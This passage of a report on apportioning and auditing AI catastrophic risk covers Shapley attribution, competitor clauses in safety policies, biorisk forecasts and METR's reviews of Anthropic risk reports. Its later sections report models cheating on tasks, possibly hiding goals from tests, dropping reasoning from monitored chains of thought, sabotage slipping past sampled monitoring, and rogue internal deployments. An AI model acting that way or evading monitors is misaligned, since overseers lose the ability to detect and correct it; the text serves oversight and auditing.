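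An attacker who has one of these models gains nothing from the other four, so AI adds 1.2 percentage points in all. Each developer adds 1.2 points compared with a world without AI, and summing the five figures gives 6 points, which is five times the actual increase. If the comparison is instead with a world that has the competitors' models, each developer adds zero, because four equivalent models would remain if it withdrew. The total is then also zero, even though AI has made an epidemic five times as likely.

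Both errors reverse when it takes two companies to cause a harm. Suppose that developer K uses developer J's model to write code for its next AI system, and that the model has a 0.2% chance each year of planting a flaw that leads to a catastrophe. J might count this risk under external use and K might count it under internal use, so the two entries would add up to 0.4%, twice the actual risk. Neither company would cause this harm alone, and either could prevent all of it by ending the arrangement.

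| Method | Five equivalent models, points | J's model used at K, points |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a world without AI | 1.2 each, sum 6.0 | 0 each, sum 0 |
| Compare with a world with the other companies' models | 0 each, sum 0 | 0.2 each, sum 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.24 each, sum 1.2 | 0.1 each, sum 0.2 |
| Actual increase | 1.2 | 0.2 |

### The Shapley value

One way to make the figures add up is to measure how much risk each developer adds when it releases its model. The first of the five then adds 1.2 points and the rest add nothing. But this attributes the whole increase to one company, even if the others released their models a week later.

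The Shapley value, which earlier averaged the effect of each factor swapped between E and F, can remove the effect of timing in the same way, by averaging over every possible order of release. Let v(S) be the increase in risk if only the developers in group S have released models. Developer i's share is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(developers before i, together with i) − v(developers before i)]

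Five developers can release their models in 120 orders, and each developer comes first in 24 of them. Each developer's share is therefore 24/120 × 1.2 = 0.24 points. The shares always sum to the total increase, and developers with equivalent models get equal shares.

Developers with different safeguards get different shares. Suppose that attackers choose the most helpful model they can find, and that developer L's safeguards are so good that its model alone would add only 0.2 points. Each of the other four would still add 1.2 alone. All five developers split the first 0.2 points, and the four with weaker safeguards split the remaining 1.0:

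L: 0.2/5 = 0.04

Each of the others: 0.2/5 + 1.0/4 = 0.29

If L then lowered its safeguards to the others' level, its share would rise from 0.04 to 0.24. The total would stay the same, and a comparison with competitors would show zero for L before and after.

Each method suits a different question. Comparing a model with a world that has no AI shows whether the model could cause the harm by itself. Comparing it with competitors' models predicts what would happen if one company withdrew and the others carried on. The Shapley value divides responsibility, for example if a government wanted AI companies to pay into a compensation fund. It doesn't predict the effect of a decision, since withdrawing one of the five equivalent models would not lower the risk, even though each model's share is 0.24 points.

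The Shapley value also depends awkwardly on the number of companies. If a sixth developer released an equivalent model, each developer's share would fall to 0.20 points even though no developer had become safer. And the calculation requires a risk estimate for every possible group of developers. Five developers form 32 groups, including the empty one, so in practice an analyst would have to assume that many of the models are interchangeable.

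### Competitors' models in company policies

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Clause as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
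| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, and if overall risk would not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
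| Microsoft | Considers how much a model helps beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers how much a model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's clause would also require the company to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. Oddly, under Meta's clause, none of the five equivalent models in the invented case would count as critical, because the epidemic could happen without any particular one of them.

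Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have all revised their policies since then, and Anthropic dropped its clause in a rewrite discussed below. The table therefore shows the policies as they stood in one month, and anyone relying on a clause should check the current version.

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards take time and money but add little safety if an attacker can use someone else's model. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

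To use the argument honestly, a company must show that a competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret, so an outsider can easily underestimate them.

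For misuse, the total stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose a fifth of would-be attackers use only L's model because it is the only one they know. While L keeps its safeguards, AI adds 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.0 point. If L lowers them to match its competitors, believing that this changes nothing, AI adds 1.2 points, an increase of 0.2.

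### How the total can grow unnoticed

Even with perfect measurement, a moving baseline can hide how much risk has accumulated. Suppose five developers each allow themselves any change that adds at most 0.05 points to the current risk, and each makes one change a quarter that adds the full 0.05. After a year the total has risen by 5 × 4 × 0.05 = 1.0 point, but no developer has reported an increase above 0.05. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the AI models of 2023, would show the full increase.

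The change can also be sudden. If one company abandons its safeguards, every policy that uses competitors as a baseline may let the others do the same, and the least responsible developer then sets the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they push standards up by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

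Biological research offers a reasonable counterexample, since one more laboratory working on a virus that many laboratories already hold may add little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories work under strict regulation. AI developers mostly don't, so nobody is responsible for keeping the total risk down when each company's contribution looks small.

Williams and colleagues also describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have become ill without their mine, and no mine alone would have caused the disease, so both simple comparisons assign zero to every mine even though the worker is certain to fall ill. The Shapley value assigns each mine a fifth of the risk. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable, and AI companies might face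 the same reasoning if several of their models contributed to one harm.

### Absolute risk and company action in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment to measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" before training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm, but a clause about competitors made the commitment conditional. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy started with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. Version 3 starts with weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

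The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes it harder to report a small marginal risk while omitting a large shared one. Besides analysing the absolute risk from each threat, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic were one of the five equivalent developers, it could not report a marginal risk of zero without also acknowledging the danger of its own model.

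A second requirement applies if Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and partly justifies continuing by comparison with competitors. It must then explain:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing further
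- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

These disclosures would let outsiders check the comparison, but Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is high enough to require them.

The policy also lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That would probably require security close to RAND's Security Level 4, a standard intended to stop state-level adversaries from stealing a model's weights. Quoting the recommendation as Anthropic's current practice would overstate its safeguards.

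Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same separation in a later proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists Anthropic's voluntary actions and principles for legislation under different headings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

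Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If only Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Suppose, however, that four of five developers have strong safeguards and the fifth has weak ones. Neither commitment to delay applies, because no developer is alone in the lead and not all competitors are safe. Anthropic would still have to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable, and the policy says it might also pause in other circumstances.

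These commitments may soon matter, because "highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

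Critics see the new policy mainly as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's charge that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and using the old clause to get out of it. That clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a small marginal risk can still help justify going ahead.

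### Forecasts of the shared total

Developers are poorly placed to estimate the total risk because it depends on everyone's models. For biological risk, the main source is a July 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios for AI capabilities.

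The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The question was about AI in general, so the increase can't be attributed to any particular company.

The medians differ by 1.2 percentage points, but the median of the experts' individual increases may be different. Suppose three experts gave baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2.0%, and raised them to 1.5%, 0.4% and 3.0% respectively. The medians would again be 0.3% and 1.5%, but the individual increases would be 1.4, 0.1 and 1.0 points, with a median of 1.0. A forecast for a world with more capable AI also does not isolate the effect of AI, because such a world may differ in other ways.

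The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the two measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added. An AI developer couldn't claim the whole reduction, because part of it depends on the companies that sell genetic material.

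Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later survey points to a current risk much lower than the 1.5% this result might seem to imply.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute surveyed 77 forecasters before and after a laboratory trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI.

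Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This forecast came from a different group than the 1.5% figure and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, so it isn't a direct revision. The broader definition should raise the probability, so it can't explain why the later median was lower. The trial suggests one explanation: models that do well on a written virology test may not help novices much at the bench. But the trial tested models that are now well over a year old. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded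 with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

AI could also add a large share of the risk under a narrower estimate, which covers epidemics started by a lone terrorist. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI let an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if an operational study also found significant results. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty.

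Uncertainty about the total carries over to each developer's share. If we assume, for illustration, that five developers have equivalent models, an increase of 1.2 percentage points works out to 0.24 points each. If the whole risk is only 0.2%, as the later survey's median suggests, AI can account for at most 0.2 points and each developer for at most 0.04.

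## Auditing an estimate when evidence is withheld

The comparisons so far have taken each developer's rating or figure as given. An audit has to examine the evidence, and much of it stays inside the company: test tasks, monitoring logs, staff surveys and details of training. An outsider can still audit the estimate, as long as the conclusion covers only what the outsider saw. The work goes in this order:

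1. Restate the claim, with its harm, period, AI models and baseline, precisely enough that something could prove it wrong.
2. Trace it to evidence by listing each statement the rating depends on and what the developer offers in support.
3. Classify each item of evidence as public, seen privately or asserted.
4. Test the inference by asking whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false.
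5. Check for omissions, such as missing answers, AI models left out, and ways of reaching a model that nobody mentions.
6. Write a conclusion that goes no further than this evidence, and say what would change it.

The label "seen privately" should come with a note of exactly what the auditor saw, because an auditor who reads a company's summary of its monitoring logs has not seen the logs themselves. The classification also depends on the reader, since for everyone else, evidence the auditor saw privately counts as asserted by the auditor.

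### An unsupported rating and a high risk

An auditor can find that a report fails to support its rating without finding that the risk is high. The auditor can reach four conclusions, and only the last is that the risk is greater than the developer claims.

| Does the report's evidence support the rating? | What else does the auditor know? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing that contradicts it | The evidence we saw supports the rating |
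| No | Other evidence points to the same rating | The rating is probably right, but the report doesn't show it |
| No | Nothing useful | We can't tell whether the rating is right |
| No | Other evidence points to a higher risk | The rating is too low |

Critics may misread the second conclusion as proof of danger, and companies may misread it as an endorsement. The conclusion matters even when the rating is correct, because the developer will probably use the same method on its next AI model. If a test would have given a reassuring result whether or not the current model was dangerous, it will also give one when the next model is dangerous.

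### The survey behind a "very low" rating

METR reached the second conclusion about Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research. The concern is that an AI model able to do research could advance a technical field, above all AI itself, faster than anyone could adapt. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) interprets the claim to be that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. This wording leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had when METR finished its review in late April.

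The rating depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. Anthropic's evidence for this claim can be sorted by what METR could see.

| Evidence | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public coding benchmark | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Public |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Public result from private tasks |
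| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, against a threshold of 0.6 | Public result from private tasks |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | Seen privately: the questions, and summaries of follow-up conversations |
| Pace of improvement between models | Relatively steady, with low confidence | Seen privately in part |
| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | No result | Asserted |

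The designer of the second set of tasks had chosen a threshold of 0.6. If a model scored below it, Anthropic could rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above it. Because that test no longer ruled the ability out and scores on the first were close to the maximum, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. An auditor should notice when a model passes a threshold and the developer then turns to softer evidence, even if the developer explains the change openly, as Anthropic did.

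The survey's main question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If sixteen people had each put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is too high to support a rating of "very low".

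Five of the 16 had answered differently at first. Three had said the replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR received only summaries of these conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction.

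One of the five never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the reply as negative. METR considered this inaccurate, since the survey had produced 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR's own March review of the sabotage report had repeated the claim that all five changed their minds. METR learned of the error only when it examined the survey again and asked for more detail.

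Even 15 clear answers would leave a lot of room. If Anthropic had drawn them at random and got no positive reply, the share of all comparable staff who would have replied positively could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

with 95% confidence. Anthropic chose people from varied roles, which is sensible in a small survey but doesn't make it a random sample. METR treated the sample size as a minor problem and the answer options as a significant one. It also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how badly calibrated such judgements are.

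The survey's framing may also have biased the answers downward. Staff read in the opening lines that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" Anthropic's next safety level, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought either could make employees understate what the model could do, though it rated the problem as minor.

Apart from the survey, Anthropic's argument had two further steps. The first assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which METR thought likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for. The second treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction. It marked its agreement with the second step "uncertain".

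METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone.

Both halves of this verdict can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% chance that the model could automate research. The survey would give the result it did 95% of the time if the model couldn't, and 60% of the time if it could, because the lowest box covers so many opinions. The result therefore lowers the chance only to 3.2%. Suppose also that months of quiet public use would follow in 10% of cases if the model had the ability, and in nearly all cases if it didn't. Observing those quiet months lowers the chance to 0.3%, so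 most of the reassurance comes from evidence outside the report.

### The original and updated reviews

METR started work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covers the report as it stood that day. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey question used to describe the improvements but the report had dropped. These expected changes removed one significant and one minor problem. METR reached the same verdict on the rating and the evidence in both versions.

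The updated version therefore assesses a text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, and promises a further review if Anthropic's final changes affect its opinion. Keeping both versions public is good practice, because readers of the second alone would learn that the presentation of the evidence was "sufficient" but not that it had contained a miscounted answer.

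Many of the steps Anthropic could take in response would take little effort. METR suggested offering staff an answer such as "very unlikely (below 1%)" or letting them enter any percentage, along with using neutral wording and a larger sample. It also wanted earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on each input to research.

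### Three reviews of Anthropic by METR

METR had already reviewed two reports on sabotage. Bowman and colleagues released the pilot report in October 2025 with reviews by METR and an internal team, as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on. On 12 March, METR (2026) published a second pair of reviews, which covered the sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated-research section |
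|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Unpublished evidence METR saw | Full report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review |
| Does METR agree with the rating? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
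| Does the argument hold up? | Well enough overall | Several claims are weak | No |

The pilot is the best example of what an auditor gains from asking questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on this text was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

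Anthropic's first answer was wrong or too confident, though nothing suggests it was dishonest. A reader of the published report couldn't have known about the problem. METR also wanted to check the answers in private interviews with employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview one, who volunteered after a company-wide appeal and said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers. One interview is weak evidence, and METR couldn't directly verify the company's figures for how much more computing power had gone into the new model, so a developer that set out to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so.

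Private evidence can also make an auditor more worried. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, describes a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

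METR's largest doubt about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 concerned the tests for dangerous goals. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it checked the two models differently. It was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests, but it still agreed with the overall rating.

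The sabotage argument probably survived because it had other support, including limits on what the model could do unnoticed and separate obstacles on each of eight pathways. The automated-research argument relied mainly on the survey. Anthropic also used the survey as its main evidence for the model's limits in the sabotage report, and METR objected to it there too.

In both 2026 reviews, METR drew confidence from the wide use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident is better evidence that a model is not automating a scientific field than that it is not sabotaging safety research. Many people would notice if a field were being automated, but successful sabotage would leave everything looking normal.

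Monitoring can narrow that gap, depending on how much of the activity it covers. METR urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a monitor reads a random 10% of sessions and recognises every bad one, a single act of sabotage has a 90% chance of going undetected. The chance that ten acts in separate sessions all go undetected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

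Each of these reviews covers one company, so they don't show how Anthropic compares with other developers. METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single assessment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without people knowing. A single assessor can apply one definition of the danger to all four companies, whose own reports don't share one.

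### Eleven months that the published text didn't reveal

All of this depends on someone asking about the right risks. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. Anthropic published its February report during that period. The Next Web quotes the company's later admission that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

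An auditor working from the February text could reasonably have concluded that the evidence supported an estimate of "very low" risk. Anthropic listed real-time filters, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, searches for published workarounds, and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters. Nothing in the text contradicted this. But the contractors were in effect exempt too, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic now says the estimate should have been "low".

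METR's reviews could not have caught the problem either, since METR did not look at the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Requesting Anthropic's alert logs would not have helped much. Logging was also switched off, so the logs would have shown no alerts from these platforms, just as they would if the traffic had been safe.

To find a gap like this, an auditor has to list every route by which anyone can reach the AI model: the public app, the paid API, cloud resellers, employees, contractors, and outside testers. For each route, the auditor then sends a harmless message that should trigger the filter and checks that the filter blocks it and records an alert. Anthropic missed the gap on the contractor platform for eleven months, and one such test message would probably have exposed it within minutes.

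Comparing the total number of exchanges with the number the filters processed would be a weaker check. The contractors' 133 million exchanges come to about 400,000 a day. If a company handled a billion exchanges a day (an invented figure), that would be 0.04% of the total and could be mistaken for a rounding error. The comparison works better when made separately for each route, because the contractor platform would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and none processed by the filters.

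In April 2026, an outsider's tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic closed it on the day it found out, and says nobody took model weights or customer data.

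*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, calls the correction of the February rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade", but Anthropic published the figures, the cause and the new rating. The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that looks for gaps in its safeguards and reports them will appear less safe than one that has never looked, so an auditor should ask every developer what it did to find them before counting how many it found.

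### Inspecting hurricane models on site

Hurricane modellers also keep some details secret, because competitors could copy their methods. Florida's commission therefore sends a professional team to the modeller's offices. The team includes specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computing. They review the answers and standard outputs that the modeller has submitted, examine trade secrets on site, including the program's source code, and question the people who wrote the code. They then report to the commission, which votes on whether the model meets its standards.

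The public never sees the secret material, but it does learn which standards Florida's commission applied and that specialists in each relevant field, working for the state, checked the model against them. METR's reviews follow a similar pattern, but METR had no published standards that Anthropic's argument had to meet, and it could only recommend changes, whereas Florida's commission can reject a model.

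Lloyd's of London, a market of many separate insurance syndicates, makes the users of catastrophe models do part of the auditing. Most syndicates license these models from vendors. Lloyd's expects the firm managing a syndicate to show that a licensed model suits the business the syndicate insures, even if the vendor is reputable. The firm has to understand the model's main assumptions, compare the results with its own claims and other evidence, and adjust for losses that the model leaves out.

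A similar duty would fill a gap that METR found in Anthropic's sabotage argument. One of the eight pathways involves other large AI developers that use Claude. METR thought Anthropic's argument about this pathway assumed that no such developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic should have stated this assumption openly. Anthropic can't easily check the assumption, but the other developer could test how Claude behaves with the permissions and monitoring it has in that company.

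Users couldn't validate every risk estimate from their own experience. A bank can compare a flood model with its own claims, but an AI company's customers can't see how often the company's model helps someone build a weapon.

### What should be public

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the current enthusiasm for verifying developers' claims is premature. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, thinks companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape control. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

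She expects this to help competitors learn from one another's safety methods. They find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they rely mainly on public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could take part in setting standards. Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, it would be harder for a company to rely on a friendly or incompetent one.

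METR's work on the survey both supports and complicates her argument. The claim was vague, as she says, and METR could not verify from Anthropic's evidence that the risk was very low. But auditing and producing evidence can go on together. The audit itself produced public evidence, since outsiders know about the survey's leading wording and the missing reply because METR examined a loose claim and published what it found. Developers may also be slow to produce better evidence until someone shows that their existing evidence is inadequate.

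Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR published an appendix on its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. Some evidence also has to stay secret for safety. An attacker could use an account of which laboratory steps a model explains well, or of a message that gets past a filter. Details of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an outsider use those agents unnoticed, and could end up in the training data of later models. For a related reason, METR's pilot review suggested removing discussions of scheming strategies from that data.

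The practical question is whether a given redaction is fair. METR applied four tests to the sabotage reports:

- how much the developer removed, and of what kind
- whether the stated reason for removing it was true
- whether the developer's interest in secrecy was in reasonable balance with the public's interest in knowing
- whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

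The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. It also thought some information from one redacted passage could have been made public with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

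The material missing from the pilot mattered more, since it concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay private but persuaded Anthropic to say publicly what kind of evidence it had shared. Any redacted report should disclose at least that much, and readers should be able to tell where text is missing, why, which claim the missing text supports, and whether someone independent has read it.

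Anthropic's August report contains a redaction that may fail the third test. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the draft, with access to internal documents, messages and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model wrote that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour, and that an abstract version could have been made public. It also wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic described the criticisms as fair and published them, but kept the incident out.

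An AI model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor of its maker, particularly in a report on whether such models can be trusted. But this criticism doesn't depend on trusting the model. Anthropic has confirmed that the incident happened, so an outside reviewer could ask to read the details and say whether they change the rating.

### Who controls the auditor

For each of these reviews, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic read the review before publication. In the pilot, the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would only guard against leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. The only change was in the sabotage review, where METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions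 but no veto.

A veto does harm even if nobody uses it, because the auditor chooses words knowing it is there. Anthropic limited the damage by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. If the agreement had kept the review itself secret, Anthropic could have suppressed a bad result without outsiders knowing.

A developer can also influence an audit less visibly, by choosing the auditor. Suppose five firms each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak report. If the developer can approach all five and publish only the best result, the chance that it gets at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it had to announce each auditor in advance and publish every result, a clean record would require all five firms to approve, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000.

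Money has a similar effect. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and so does an unpaid auditor whose work depends on continued access to unreleased models. In Florida, the state engages the professional team, so a modeller can't replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one. AI audits could work the same way if an industry levy paid for them and a regulator assigned the auditors. People who understand these systems would still be scarce, and many of them have worked at the companies or may want to.

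Anthropic's policy largely lets Anthropic decide whether outsiders review its risk reports. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review by outsiders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a risk report but had not demanded one for the August report. Zvi thinks it should at least do so next time.

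Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for long periods, with continuing access to its systems and staff. They could test the contractor platform at any time, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished report mostly learns about the things its writers thought of. METR had a small part of this access through a message channel it shared with Anthropic staff. However, evaluators who work beside a company's employees for months may come to share their assumptions, and the more confidential information they see, the less they can publish. They would need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and some protection against losing access if a conclusion is unwelcome.

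Access after an accident needs its own rules, because the company then has the most to hide and logs may soon disappear. In July 2026, METR set out which questions an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer, what access it might need and how to share its findings.

### What the law requires

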